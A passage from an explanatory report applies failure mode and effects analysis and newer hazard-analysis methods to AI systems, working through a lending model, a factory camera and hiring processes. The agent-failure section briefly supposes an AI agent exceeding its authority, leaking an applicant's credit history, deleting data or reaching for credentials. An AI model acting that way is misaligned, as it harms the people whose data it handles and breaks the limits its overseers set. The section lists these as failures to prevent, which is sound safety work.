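| Pipeline step | Preprocess data |
| Guide word (a prompt for ideas) | Missing |
| Failure mode | Insufficient data preprocessing |
| Possible cause | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias |
| Best practice | Standardise data-cleaning procedures |
| Effect, severity, occurrence, detection, RPN, action, owner | For the team to complete |

This row closely matches one of the lender's faults, the blank credit histories of many immigrants. A team that worked through the template before launch might well have asked how the model handled blanks.

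The 2025 version helped less with the lender's other data fault, the label that counted late payers as defaulters, because it had no separate step for defining the outcome a model learns to predict. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) adds a step for constructing this "ground truth". The health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness shows why this step was needed, since every later step could have gone well without removing the bias. The paper also adds a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards to the whole system, and provides scoring criteria specific to machine learning because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous.

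The ready-made entries have drawbacks. For inadequate feature engineering, a poor choice or construction of input variables, the template suggests documenting all transformations of the data. Documentation would help someone find the problem later but would not improve the variables, so a team that copied the entry could mark the row complete without fixing the fault. The template also follows the development of the model, so a lender would have to add its own rows for a reviewer who overturns refusals unevenly. Schmitt and colleagues say the template is not a stand-alone tool and belongs within a wider safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

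### Tools, agents and organisations

An AI agent can fail in ways that a model producing a single estimate cannot, because it uses tools, keeps a memory and takes actions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose an "AI-FMEA" that sorts failures into four levels:

- Level 1, technical components: a model, data source or piece of software gives a wrong result.
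- Level 2, the operational loop: the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory, skips a check or fails to stop.
- Level 3, conduct: the agent does something it had no authority to do.
- Level 4, networks and governance: failures arise from the way several agents, or the people overseeing them, work together.

Suppose the lender used an agent to email employers about missing pay data. The agent would fail at level 2 if it kept sending the same email. It would fail at level 3 if it attached the applicant's credit history, even if the employer replied with the right figure.

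Pan and colleagues list typical causes, warning signs and controls for each failure mode. The table gives a selection.

| Failure mode | Level | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or environment failure | 1–2 | Sudden rise in tool errors | Health monitoring, automatic cut-offs |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | 2 | Repeated use of stale or unsupported claims | Filters on what enters memory, expiry of old entries |
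| Unsafe action | 2–3 | Attempts to delete data or reach credentials | Minimal permissions, an independent check before each action |
| Information lost between agents | 4 | Critical facts missing after a handover | Structured handovers with source excerpts |
| Harmful group behaviour | 4 | Conformity, deadlock | Arbitration, preservation of dissenting views |

Organisational weaknesses matter in the analysis mostly because they let technical failures go unnoticed. Pan and colleagues list unclear escalation rules, people's tendency to trust automated results, incomplete classification of incidents and weak control over changes. At the lender, nobody compares the reviewer's overrides across groups of applicants, and the analysis should include that gap just as it would a software fault.

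The AI-FMEA table can help a team find failure modes, but it has no scores for severity, occurrence or detection, so the team has to decide for itself which to address first.

### What goes wrong when ranks are multiplied

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, argues that the RPN is meaningless because it is calculated by multiplying three ranks. Ranks give the order of items but not the distance between them, so severity 10 is worse than severity 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplication makes sense only for quantities with equal intervals and a true zero, such as weights or sums of money.

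The radiotherapy scale for occurrence illustrates the problem. Its lowest score covers frequencies below 0.01%, and its highest covers frequencies above 5%. If two failure modes at opposite ends of the scale have equal severity and detection scores, their RPNs differ by a factor of ten, although one happens at least 500 times as often as the other.

Multiplying the scores can also rank trivial failures above grave ones. In the hospital example, poor reading conditions can lead to serious harm to a patient, but their RPN is only 40 (severity 10, occurrence 2, detection 2). A failure that people hardly notice has an RPN of 60 if it scores 2 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 6 for detection. A team that worked through the list in order of RPN would address the minor failure first. Miscommunication about treatment (20) also ranks below improper input (30), although its severity score is twice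 as high.

RPNs are also unevenly spread. Wheeler notes that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different RPNs, and up to 24 combinations share a single value. An RPN of 360 exceeds the RPNs of 862 combinations, though it is just over a third of the maximum of 1,000.

Wheeler still considers FMEA worth doing at the design stage, when there are no data on failures. To rank failures, he recommends scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and writing the digits side by side, with severity first, then occurrence, then detection. This avoids multiplying ranks, but any difference in severity outweighs the other two factors. A failure coded 311, which is moderately severe but very rare and easily caught, would rank above one coded 255, which is slightly less severe but happens constantly and goes undetected.

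### Replies from industry

Several engineers who commented on Wheeler's article replied that competent teams never relied on the RPN alone. One sorted failures into three classes by severity and used the RPN only within each class. Another thought that arguments over scoring distracted teams from the more important job of describing failure modes and their causes properly. According to Quality Digest (2020), industry practice already required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN.

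A commenter also suggested replacing the ranks with real quantities, such as the cost of a failure and the probabilities that it happens and goes undetected, but conceded that exact figures are hard to obtain. Multiplying these quantities is valid arithmetic and gives an expected loss. Pan and colleagues propose a similar measure for AI agents, which multiplies the probability of a violation by its average severity. They also warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic, so the average may depend heavily on events too rare to appear in the records.

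The 2019 automotive handbook replaced the RPN with Action Priority, a set of tables that convert a team's three scores into a "high", "medium" or "low" priority. Severity carries the most weight, then occurrence, then detection. The team must act on a high priority or write down a strong justification for not acting. It should do one or the other for a medium priority, and need do neither for a low one. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) also introduced Action Priority, and Barsalou reports that the standard lets teams choose between it and the RPN.

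The tables separate some cases that the RPN treats alike. In one of Barsalou's examples, two failures share an RPN of 120. One has severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, and its priority is high. The other has severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10, and its priority is low. The results for the hospital example are less reassuring:

| Failure | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust model | 240 | Medium |
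| Misinterpretation due to faulty AI output | 120 | High |
| Misinterpretation due to human error | 120 | Low |
| Poor reading conditions | 40 | Low |
| Barely noticeable failure (severity 2, occurrence 5, detection 6) | 60 | Low |

The hospital's scales differ from the car industry's, so this compares only the two ranking rules. Poor reading conditions and the barely noticeable failure both get a low priority, so the graver failure no longer ranks below the other, but it does not rank above it either. The older rule about severities of 9 and 10 would have required attention to poor reading conditions. The model also drops below the faulty interpretation, because its detection score had put it at the top and the tables give detection the least weight. An assessor worried mainly about errors that nobody notices may have good reason to keep checking the detection scores.

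Barsalou also tested whether Action Priority saves work, using 10,000 simulated combinations of scores. Acting only on high priorities required 3,199 actions, compared with 5,141 when acting on every RPN of 100 or more. Acting on medium priorities as well removed the saving. Real teams do not choose scores at random, so the proportions in an actual FMEA could be quite different. Barsalou stresses that the tables rank actions and do not measure the level of risk.

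### Failure modes that nobody listed

A team can rank only the failure modes it has thought of. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tested how much earlier analyses of the Radiation Planning Assistant had missed. This web-based system from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas outlines tumours and organs on scans and produces radiotherapy plans. Experts had analysed it twice, finding 68 failure modes in one type of plan and 290 in the wider process.

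Team members each used a language model of their choice to suggest failure modes, and some supplied it with the system's user guides. The four models (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller open models) proposed 190 failure modes in total. The team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that were usable and absent from the earlier analyses. The experts then scored these without consulting the models' own scores.

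Most of the new failure modes were minor, with an average RPN of 36. Only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study, and all three concerned people's responsibilities:

| Failure mode | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff skip a quality check, assuming the system has done it | 5 | 8 | 9 | 360 |
| Each person silently leaves responsibility to others | 4 | 8 | 8 | 256 |
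| Nobody has the job of checking the outlines | 4 | 6 | 8 | 192 |

Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, although they had safeguards against them. The result is good evidence that a long list of failure modes can still have important gaps, but weaker evidence that language models fill those gaps better than people do, because no fresh team of experts repeated the exercise without a model. The count also depends on how finely the team divides failures. An earlier analysis had included "necessary physics QA not performed", but Nair and colleagues count the skipped check as new because it is caused by confusion over roles instead of too much trust in automation.

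The language models were much less useful for scoring. Their average RPN was 110, three times the experts' 36, mainly because they gave higher scores for severity (7.3 against 4.1) and detection (5.4 against 2.8). They also ranked the failure modes differently. Nair and colleagues report a concordance index of 0.53, which means that models and experts agreed on which of two failure modes was riskier about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models were older than today's best, and the team did not standardise its prompts, so newer models with careful instructions might agree with experts more closely.

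Biased output for specific ethnic groups was fourth on the experts' list, with a severity of 5, an occurrence of 7 and a detection score of 3. Its RPN of 105 fell below the threshold. The three scores reflect how badly, how often and how visibly the system fails, but not whether the harm falls mostly on one group. Adaptations of FMEA to fairness and other characteristics are meant to fill this gap.

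## Methods that tie fairness, transparency and other characteristics to components

An ordinary FMEA sheet has no column for the trustworthiness characteristic that a failure mode damages or for the people the failure harms. Three newer methods add this information in different ways. *TAI-PRM* (Vyhmeister and Castane, 2024) sorts failure modes into families that correspond to characteristics. *FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) covers only fairness and includes the affected groups in its scoring. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) marks hazards on a map of a whole process, so it can include conditions that lead to unfair treatment when no component has failed.

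| Method | What analysts list | What they score | Location they get |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI-PRM | Failure modes, each with a characteristic and a kind of cause | Severity, occurrence and detection, combined by characteristic and by component | An AI component and a kind of cause, such as data |
| FMEA-AI | Failure modes and the groups they affect | Likelihood and severity of unfairness | A component, a failure mode and a group |
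| Fairness Hazard Analysis | Hazards in a process that people and software share | Impact and likelihood, in words | A step in the process, and the next decision it affects |

### FMEA in earlier audits

Two earlier audit frameworks had applied FMEA to ethical problems. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues described a five-stage internal audit for technology companies: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The auditors begin the FMEA during mapping, use it to decide which risks to test, and revise it after testing. They identify the company principles that the system could put at risk in their final analysis.

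*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) follows a similar sequence for AI in health care. The auditor considers which errors the system could make in a particular clinical task, which components might contribute to them and how they would affect patients. The auditor tests the system by looking for patterns in known errors, comparing subgroups of patients and trying inputs chosen to make the system fail. In both audits, the team measures some of the failures it suspects instead of relying only on expert scores, but auditors still link failure modes to principles largely by judgement.

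Industry practitioners seem open to this kind of analysis. Jatho, Kroll and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners about how they manage social and ethical risks, and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and to system-theoretic process analysis, a top-down safety method. The researchers describe current practice as disjointed and inconsistent, and conclude that the two methods could give it a suitable structure. Because the practitioners were reacting to a proposal, the interviews provide little evidence of how well either method works in use.

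### Characteristics as families of failure modes

TAI-PRM is a risk management framework for manufacturers. It follows ISO 31000, and a factory that already runs an FMEA can merge it with the TAI-PRM analysis. Vyhmeister and Castane, of University College Cork, developed the framework in ASSISTANT, a European research project with five academic and seven industrial partners.

The framework has 11 families of failure modes, which come from the seven European requirements. Vyhmeister and Castane split three requirements in two, separating robustness from safety, privacy from data governance, and societal from environmental well-being. They then added a family for users' values. A catalogue of more than 130 failure modes gives each one a definition, an example, a family and a "driver", the kind of source it comes from. There are five drivers:

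- Physical: power supplies, cables, lenses, sensors, robot parts.
- Social: the values and biases of people in the organisation.
- Data: quality, quantity, bias and security.
- User and system interface: missing instructions or information, careless or malicious use.
- Algorithm: the problem-solving procedure and the way the code behaves when it runs.

The family tag shows what a failure damages, and the driver tag suggests where to look for it. At the lender, the blank credit histories and the faulty label would both belong to the bias family with a data driver, while the uneven overrides would have a social driver. An assessor who has found an approval gap can therefore pull every bias entry from the catalogue as a list of possible causes. The tags do not distinguish the two data faults or show which possible causes produced the gap, so the assessor still has to test the components.

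### A camera that looks for workers

Vyhmeister and Castane demonstrate the framework on a component that detects human bodies and predicts what task a worker is doing. It belongs to the real-time control system of a factory where workers and robots move between stations. The component has three functions: computer vision, learning and interaction with robots. The team rated the first two as limited risk and the third as high risk, using the AI Act's risk levels.

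The published example covers only computer vision. The component was at an early stage and had no operating records, so the scores are expert judgements.

| Family | Failure mode | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Poor representation of human traits | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |
| Robustness | Disruptive traits | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Robustness | Improper software use | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
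| Robustness | Interface handling | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Transparency | Lack of explainable protocols | 5 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| Transparency | Lack of documentation | 10 | 4 | 5 | 200 |
| Safety | Lack of a contingency plan | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The team weighted the failure modes equally within each family, then added the family scores to get a total for the component. Robustness scored 57.5, transparency 150 and safety 50, for a total of 257.5. Under the framework, a limited-risk component can score up to 400, so the team ended the analysis without changing the system.

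It is odd that nobody had to write documentation, since the team gave its absence the highest possible occurrence score and the highest RPN on the sheet. Tolerating missing documentation saves a factory a little work now but makes every later fault harder to find. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could trace the bias in the health algorithm only because they had its inputs, predictions and target.

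Filing each failure mode under only one family can hide problems, as poor representation of human traits shows. Vyhmeister and Castane give the example of a training dataset without the accessories that make people harder to recognise. If the missing accessories were headscarves, the camera would overlook some workers more often than others, and the failure mode would belong under bias as well as robustness. The team did not score bias for this function, so the sheet would not show the problem. Allowing two families per failure mode would be an easy fix.

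Whether or not scores for different characteristics can be added, equal weights make each family's figure an average, so finding another minor failure can lower it. If a careful analyst found a fifth robustness failure with an RPN of only 5, the family's figure would fall from 57.5 to 47, although the system had not become any safer. The framework's intended weights, each failure mode's share of all failures, would reduce this effect, but they would count frequency twice because the occurrence score already includes it.

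The total is also on a different scale from the limits. A single RPN cannot exceed 1,000, but a sum over three families can reach 3,000. A component scored on ten families could exceed the limit of 400 with a harmless average of 45 per family.

### Limits that few failures reach

The framework has four possible responses to a risk. A company can tolerate it and keep monitoring, treat it by changing the system or adding safeguards, transfer responsibility for it to someone else, or terminate the development or use of the system. The table of limits covers three of these. The figures in brackets are the number of score combinations, out of 1,000, that fall in each range.

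| Risk level of the AI system | Tolerate | Treat | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1–800 (993) | 801–1,000 (7) | None |
| Limited | 1–400 (898) | 401–1,000 (102) | None |
| High | 1–200 (710) | 201–800 (283) | 801–1,000 (7) |
| Unacceptable | None | None | 1–1,000 (1,000) |

For a high-risk system, only seven combinations of scores lead to termination: three tens, two tens and a nine in any order, or a ten and two nines in any order. A failure with severity 10, occurrence 10 and detection 8 has an RPN of exactly 800, so the company only has to treat it. The company may tolerate a failure with severity 10, occurrence 2 and detection 10, which has an RPN of 200, even though it would be catastrophic and very hard to detect.

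These limits do not match the procedure that Vyhmeister and Castane describe for setting them. Their example uses quartiles, with termination for anything in the top quarter. About three quarters of the 1,000 combinations have an RPN of 240 or less, so a termination limit based on the combinations would be close to 240. The published limits of 200, 400 and 800 are instead fractions of the maximum score. Because RPNs cluster at the low end, less than 1% of the combinations have an RPN above 800.

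The difference would matter to the lender, whose system is in the high-risk class. Its weekly-pay fault scored 486, which is high enough to require treatment. Adding the minimum-wage check lowers the score to 162, and the lender could then stop treatment without fixing the faulty code.

Vyhmeister and Castane present the ranges as a first expression of risk appetite, the amount of risk an organisation will accept. They say the ranges need refinement and that companies can change them within what the AI Act allows. A company could sensibly lower them and adopt the car industry's rule that severities of 9 and 10 always need attention. The catalogue of families and drivers does not depend on the ranges, so it would remain useful if a company discarded them. Vyhmeister and Castane have applied the catalogue only in manufacturing, however, so a lender or hospital would need to add its own failure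 modes.

### Affected groups inside the scoring

A single score for each failure mode can hide who is harmed. Li and Chignell designed FMEA-AI for organisations that need to know which groups of users suffer most when a particular component fails. They contrast it with the impact assessments that regulators use, which give a system one overall risk level.

The method defines fairness as satisfying people's claims in proportion to the strength of those claims, an idea that the philosopher John Broome developed. A person has a claim to something when others owe it to them.

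Suppose one applicant qualifies for a loan of $10,000 and another for $6,000, and a fault reduces both offers by $3,000. The first applicant is offered 70% of the amount they qualify for and the second only 50%, so the fault is unfair to the second even though both lose the same sum. Reducing each offer by 30% would have been proportional.

At the lender, creditworthy applicants have equal claims to approval, so a fault is unfair if it denies approval to a larger share of one group than another. The following illustrative scores show how a team could apply this to one failure mode, missing credit histories from abroad. In the earlier replacement test, restoring those histories alone raised approvals among creditworthy immigrants from 60% to 70%, so the fault denies loans to 10% of them. Suppose it also affects 0.3% of creditworthy long-term residents because they once lived abroad. The team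 scores the fault as more severe for immigrants because other lenders probably lack their histories too.

| Group | Creditworthy applicants who lose a loan | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 10% | 10 | 8 | 9 | 720 |
| Long-term residents | 0.3% | 6 | 5 | 9 | 270 |
| Both together, if one in ten is an immigrant | 1.27% | 8 | 6 | 9 | 432 |

This fault would rank below the weekly-pay fault, which scored 486, on the combined sheet, but it ranks well above that fault on the sheet for immigrants. The weekly-pay fault might mainly affect young applicants, so the lender would also have to split its row by group before deciding which fault to repair first.

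The unfairness lies in the difference between the two groups' RPNs, so neither RPN measures it alone. A lender that aimed only to shrink the difference could delete the residents' credit histories, which would serve everyone equally badly. Broome's account of fairness allows this result, because claims are satisfied equally when none of them is satisfied. A lender therefore needs a measure of total harm as well as the group scores.

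Li and Chignell call their definition objective, but someone first has to decide what gives a person a claim. The verdict on the health algorithm depended on whether patients' claims rested on their future costs or on their illness, and the lender must similarly decide who counts as creditworthy. Once the claims are settled, the analysis can be more exact. Li and Chignell suggest that testing or formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour, could establish with high certainty how a system distributes a good.

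The extra detail also has drawbacks. A sheet with 20 failure modes and six groups has 120 rows to score, and some of the groups will be too small for a reliable estimate. The lender needs to know which applicants belong to each group, which may mean collecting data it would not otherwise hold. Vyhmeister and Castane also object that this use of FMEA covers only one characteristic. This is fair, but scoring by group could also show whether a privacy or robustness failure falls mainly on one group.

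### Hazards on the steps of a process

An FMEA has no obvious row for unfair treatment by a component that meets its specification, such as an accurate model that keeps rejecting applicants with short credit histories. Fairness Hazard Analysis can include such treatment.

The method adapts preliminary hazard analysis, a top-down technique that safety engineers use before they know the details of a design. It has four steps, which analysts repeat when the process changes:

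1. System definition. Draw the activities, the people and software that carry them out, and the information that passes between them.
2. Hazard identification. Examine each step for conditions that could lead to unfair treatment.
3. Hazard assessment. Describe the consequences of each hazard, follow it to the decisions it could affect, and rate its impact and likelihood.
4. Mitigation planning. Change the process to prevent, detect or compensate for the unfair outcome.

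Analysts use eight known sources of unfairness in software as prompts, among them historical bias, unrepresentative training data, incomplete requirements and people's own prejudices. They rate impact from "none" to "critical" and likelihood from "rare" to "systemic", which means that a hazard is built into the rules or structure of the process. An impact of "none" always means no risk. For the other impacts, the risk depends on the likelihood:

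| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Likely | Medium | Medium-high | High | High |
| Systemic | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |

This avoids multiplying ranks, which undermines the RPN. It also drops the detection score, so a hazard that nobody would notice gets no higher priority than an obvious one with the same impact and likelihood. For the lender, a prejudiced reviewer whose overrides anyone can count would get the same priority as a faulty label that had gone unnoticed for years.

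Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, in *Fairness as a First-Class Requirement*, first tried the method on a constructed hiring process. One program extracts information from applications, an AI system ranks the candidates, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. A fourth node keeps the records. Three analysts found eight hazards, including these:

| Step | Hazard | Impact | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
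| Extraction | The program does not recognise foreign degrees | High | Likely | High |
| Extraction | The job description favours a "native English speaker" | Moderate | Possible | Medium-high |
| AI ranking | The model learned from past hires, who were mostly men | High | Likely | High |
| AI ranking | Degrees from prestigious universities raise scores | None | Likely | None |
| Recruiter | The recruiter relies too heavily on the ranking | High | Likely | High |

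The analysts proposed a mitigation for each hazard except university prestige. To address the recruiter's reliance on the ranking, they added a second recruiter who reviews the shortlist independently and discusses any disagreements with the first.

They rated the impact of university prestige as "none" because the employer wants to favour candidates from prestigious universities. If people from poorer families are less likely to attend such universities, the ranking disadvantages them whatever the employer intends. The developers of the health algorithm also intended it to predict costs. In the first version of the method, a difference could be rated "none" if it was intentional or justified. The 2026 version requires it to be both intentional and justified, and to raise no fairness concerns. Analysts also record these decisions so that others can challenge them.

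The ratings have changed too. In the first paper, the language requirement has moderate impact, possible likelihood and a medium-high risk rating. The later table lists that combination of impact and likelihood as medium risk.

### Two real hiring processes

Broccia and colleagues then applied the method to a European manufacturer and a school within a Swiss university. They interviewed the people in charge of hiring, diagrammed each process and asked the same people to correct the description. Two researchers independently marked hazards on printed diagrams before agreeing on a list.

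| | Manufacturer | University school |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 2,000 | About 150 |
| Practitioners who took part | 1 | 2 |
| Activities and decision points on the map | 45 | 70 |
| Hazards | 15 | 14 |
| Hazards that both researchers found | 7 | 6 |
| Hazards that only one found | 8 | 8 |
| Share of process elements with a hazard | 27% | 17% |

Only four of the 29 hazards concerned AI, so an assessor who examined only the AI tools would have missed the other 25. One of the four was that candidates could gain an advantage by preparing with the same language model the school uses to write interview questions. The hazards unrelated to AI included job descriptions written around a favoured candidate, tired reviewers, and senior committee members who dominate a discussion.

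The percentages are less informative than they seem because they depend on how detailed each map is. Both organizations had about 12 affected elements, but the manufacturer's map has 45 elements and the school's has 70, so the school's percentage is lower. A more detailed map of the manufacturer's process would probably have lowered its percentage without any change in how it hires.

The two researchers found fewer than half of the hazards in common, which suggests that they missed others. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two counts, and the same calculation can estimate the number of hazards. At the manufacturer, one researcher found nine hazards and the other 13, with seven in common, so the estimated total is 9 × 13 ÷ 7, or about 17. The school's figures also give about 17. Each organization's combined list may therefore lack two or three hazards.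 The true number is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find and that the researchers miss them independently, whereas two people with similar training are likely to overlook the same things.

The practitioners improved the analysis. The school's managers rejected the claim that nobody oversaw the process, because one of them was responsible for it and no appointment could go ahead without the required signatures. They also pointed to informal staffing arrangements outside the map, which the researchers had not considered. The manufacturer's director agreed that the layout of a CV could influence a reviewer but refused to introduce a standard application form, because it would make the company's first contact with candidates impersonal.

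This feedback is useful evidence that the hazards are plausible, but it comes from three people who run the processes being studied, and no job applicants took part. The study did not compare hiring outcomes between groups or test the mitigations, so it does not show whether anyone was treated unfairly or whether the mitigations would help. Broccia and colleagues also did not test whether different analysts would give the same ratings. They proposed mitigations for every hazard, so they did not use the ratings to choose which hazards the organisations would address.

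The method would be most useful to the lender before a replacement test, because a map of hazards could show which few of the 32 possible versions of the system are worth building.

### Which characteristics fit a component

Some components matter much more than others for a given characteristic. Tech Policy Press' *How Engineers Can Prevent Bias in AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* proposes weighting each part of a self-driving car by its connection with fairness. The camera could receive 10 out of 10, because it has to capture dark skin as well as light skin. The AI processing that follows also has a strong connection with fairness, while the activation system has a weak one. Engineers who had recorded the camera's weight would have a reason to reject a cheaper camera that captured some pedestrians less well.

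A similar exercise at the lender shows how much of each characteristic a component sheet can hold:

| Characteristic | A failure mode that fits one component | What the sheet is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The income code misreads weekly pay | Small changes in several inputs that matter only together |
| Privacy | The applicant database is open to the internet | Two harmless datasets that identify a person when combined |
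| Transparency | The explanation service names the wrong field | Whether the applicant can do anything with a correct explanation |
| Fairness | Credit histories from abroad are missing | Refusals that two faults cause jointly |
| Human oversight | The reviewer's screen omits the applicant's debts | Whether the reviewer has the time and authority to disagree |
| Accountability | The system keeps no log of overrides | Who has to answer for the approval gap |

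Robustness and privacy are the easiest characteristics to tie to components, because engineers can often state what a component has to withstand or protect and then test whether it does. Transparency can be tied to components when it means records and explanations. Fairness is harder to tie to components because it is measured by comparing final outcomes, but many causes of unfairness are faults in data or rules that an analyst can list.

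Societal well-being is much harder to divide among components. The team in the factory example set out to score societal and environmental well-being and found no failure modes for either. A team can measure some parts of environmental harm, such as the energy that retraining uses, and TAI-PRM recommends retraining less often and using smaller datasets where performance allows. But a worksheet about one camera has no comparable place to record a loss of skilled work across a region.

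An entry may also be missing because analysts did not know to look for the hazard. Rainer and Menon (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, observe that guidance and standards already cover hazards such as a lack of fairness or transparency, but consider others harder to identify, including people's excessive trust in automation and the flattening of cultural differences. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* links the method to eight ethical principles, including accountability, but warns that a bottom-up analysis cannot detect complex ethical failures of a whole system. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) gives the same warning.

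Accountability fits these methods worst. An FMEA needs an occurrence score, but the absence of a responsible person is a constant condition that does damage when something else goes wrong. TAI-PRM has a family for accountability but handles it by assigning duties. Developers answer for design faults, and users answer for operation and for faults that follow from their own requirements. Users also have to define the unforeseen interactions for which neither side is accountable. Fairness Hazard Analysis treats a lack of oversight as a hazard to the whole process, and the school's managers could refute it only by naming the person in charge.

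The lender could name an owner for every component and still have this problem. An engineer would be responsible for the income code, a data team for the credit histories and the reviewer for each override, and each could truthfully report that their part met its specification. None of them would have to explain why creditworthy immigrants are approved less often than residents. The lender would need to give one manager that duty and the power to order repairs in all five components.

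## Failures that arise between components

Some failures involve no faulty component that could be repaired. Every component meets its specification, and the harm comes from how the components work together. An analyst who examines components one at a time can easily miss such a failure, and critics of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) regard this as its main weakness when applied to AI systems.

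### Khlaaf's objection to FMEA

In 2023, Khlaaf argued that FMEA and other techniques from hardware safety do not suit AI systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers use FMEA on hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Radiation, for example, can disable an electronic part that has no design defect.
2. Software failures are systematic. They have a definite cause, and they recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design.
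3. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so developers cannot predict its behaviour from its design.
4. Harm can emerge from interactions between parts, or from the system's intended function, while every part meets its specification.
5. So a team that lists parts and rates how often they fail will measure the wrong thing and miss many of the harms.

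Software does fail systematically, but this limits FMEA less than it might seem. The lender's weekly-pay fault is systematic because the code gets every weekly wage wrong and every monthly wage right. The team could still score its occurrence, because 4% of applicants are paid weekly. That score measures how often applicants trigger the fault, not the code's failure rate, so it could double without any change to the software if the lender began advertising to shift workers.

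Emergent harm is a more serious problem. Khlaaf contrasts two requirements for a self-driving car: it must move into the correct lane before a turn, and it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could reach the correct lane every time and still cause collisions. An FMEA team starts from a list of functions, so if the list contains only "reach the correct lane", the team will look for ways to end up in the wrong one. The team can add the safety requirement to the list only if someone thinks of it.

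People who have used FMEA on AI systems credit it with more breadth. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, call it "especially comprehensive" for processes because the analyst has to examine every step in detail. A team can also add rows to the FMEA table for handovers between steps. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed in isolation, but a team that examined the handover from the document store to the model might well have recorded that a procedure could arrive without its expiry date.

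A team cannot examine every interaction this way, however. The lender's five components form 26 groups of two or more, and 20 components would form more than a million, so the team needs a way to choose which interactions to examine.

Khlaaf also allows for using FMEA to find component defects within a wider analysis of system behaviour, so the disagreement is fairly narrow. An FMEA is a good way to find a misread pay field, but on its own it is weak evidence that the lending system is safe.

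### Control and feedback at the lender

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the whole system. It is based on an accident model that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s, in which safety emerges from the way people, technology and organisations control one another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps:

1. Purpose. Analysts name the losses people want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system, which encloses what its designers and operators can control.
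2. Control structure. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It sends control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the process it controls.
3. Unsafe control actions. For each control action, they look for circumstances in which taking it, not taking it, or taking it at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time could lead to a hazard.
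4. Loss scenarios. They work out why a controller might act unsafely, for example because feedback is missing or the process model is wrong. They then write safety requirements to prevent it.

The lender wants to avoid two losses: creditworthy applicants missing out on loans, and households taking on debt they cannot repay. The matching hazards are that the system refuses people who would repay and approves people who would not. Suppose three people or teams exercise control:

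| Controller | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Credit manager | Sets the approval threshold | Comments from the reviewer |
| Data team | Retrains the model once a year | Repayment records of past borrowers |
| Reviewer | Confirms or overturns provisional refusals | The applicant's row and the explanation, for refusals only |

The reviewer never sees a provisional approval, and so gets no feedback on wrongful approvals. The analysts next consider how each control action could be unsafe:

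| | Reviewer overturns a refusal | Manager raises the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | An applicant who would repay gets no loan | The lender keeps refusing people who would repay |
| Taken when harmful | An applicant who cannot repay gets a loan | The lender approves more people who cannot repay |
| Wrong time | The applicant has already borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate | The change comes after a year of needless refusals |
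| Wrong duration | Does not apply to a single act | A temporary increase stays in place after the reason for it has gone |

In one loss scenario, the manager raises the threshold when this is harmful. The reviewer reads 3,000 provisional refusals a year but no approvals, and so can learn that the model is too strict but not that it is too lenient. The reviewer tells the manager that some refusals seem harsh, and the manager, who gets no other feedback, raises the threshold from 20% to 30%. The lender then approves another 800 applicants with an average default risk of 25%, and 200 of them fail to repay. The defaults appear in the repayment records, but those go to the data team, which has no say over the threshold.

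No component has failed. The records are accurate, the model estimated the risks correctly, the software applied the threshold as set, the explanations named the right fields, and the reviewer read every file. An FMEA team would probably miss the problem, because it would list ways the reviewer could fail at assigned tasks, and no one is assigned to check approvals. The STPA team would instead add a requirement that the reviewer and the manager receive a random sample of approved applications every month and later learn how those borrowers repaid.

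The analysis depends on an accurate diagram. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the manager already received default figures would draw an arrow for them and miss the gap.

### Both methods on a text-to-image system

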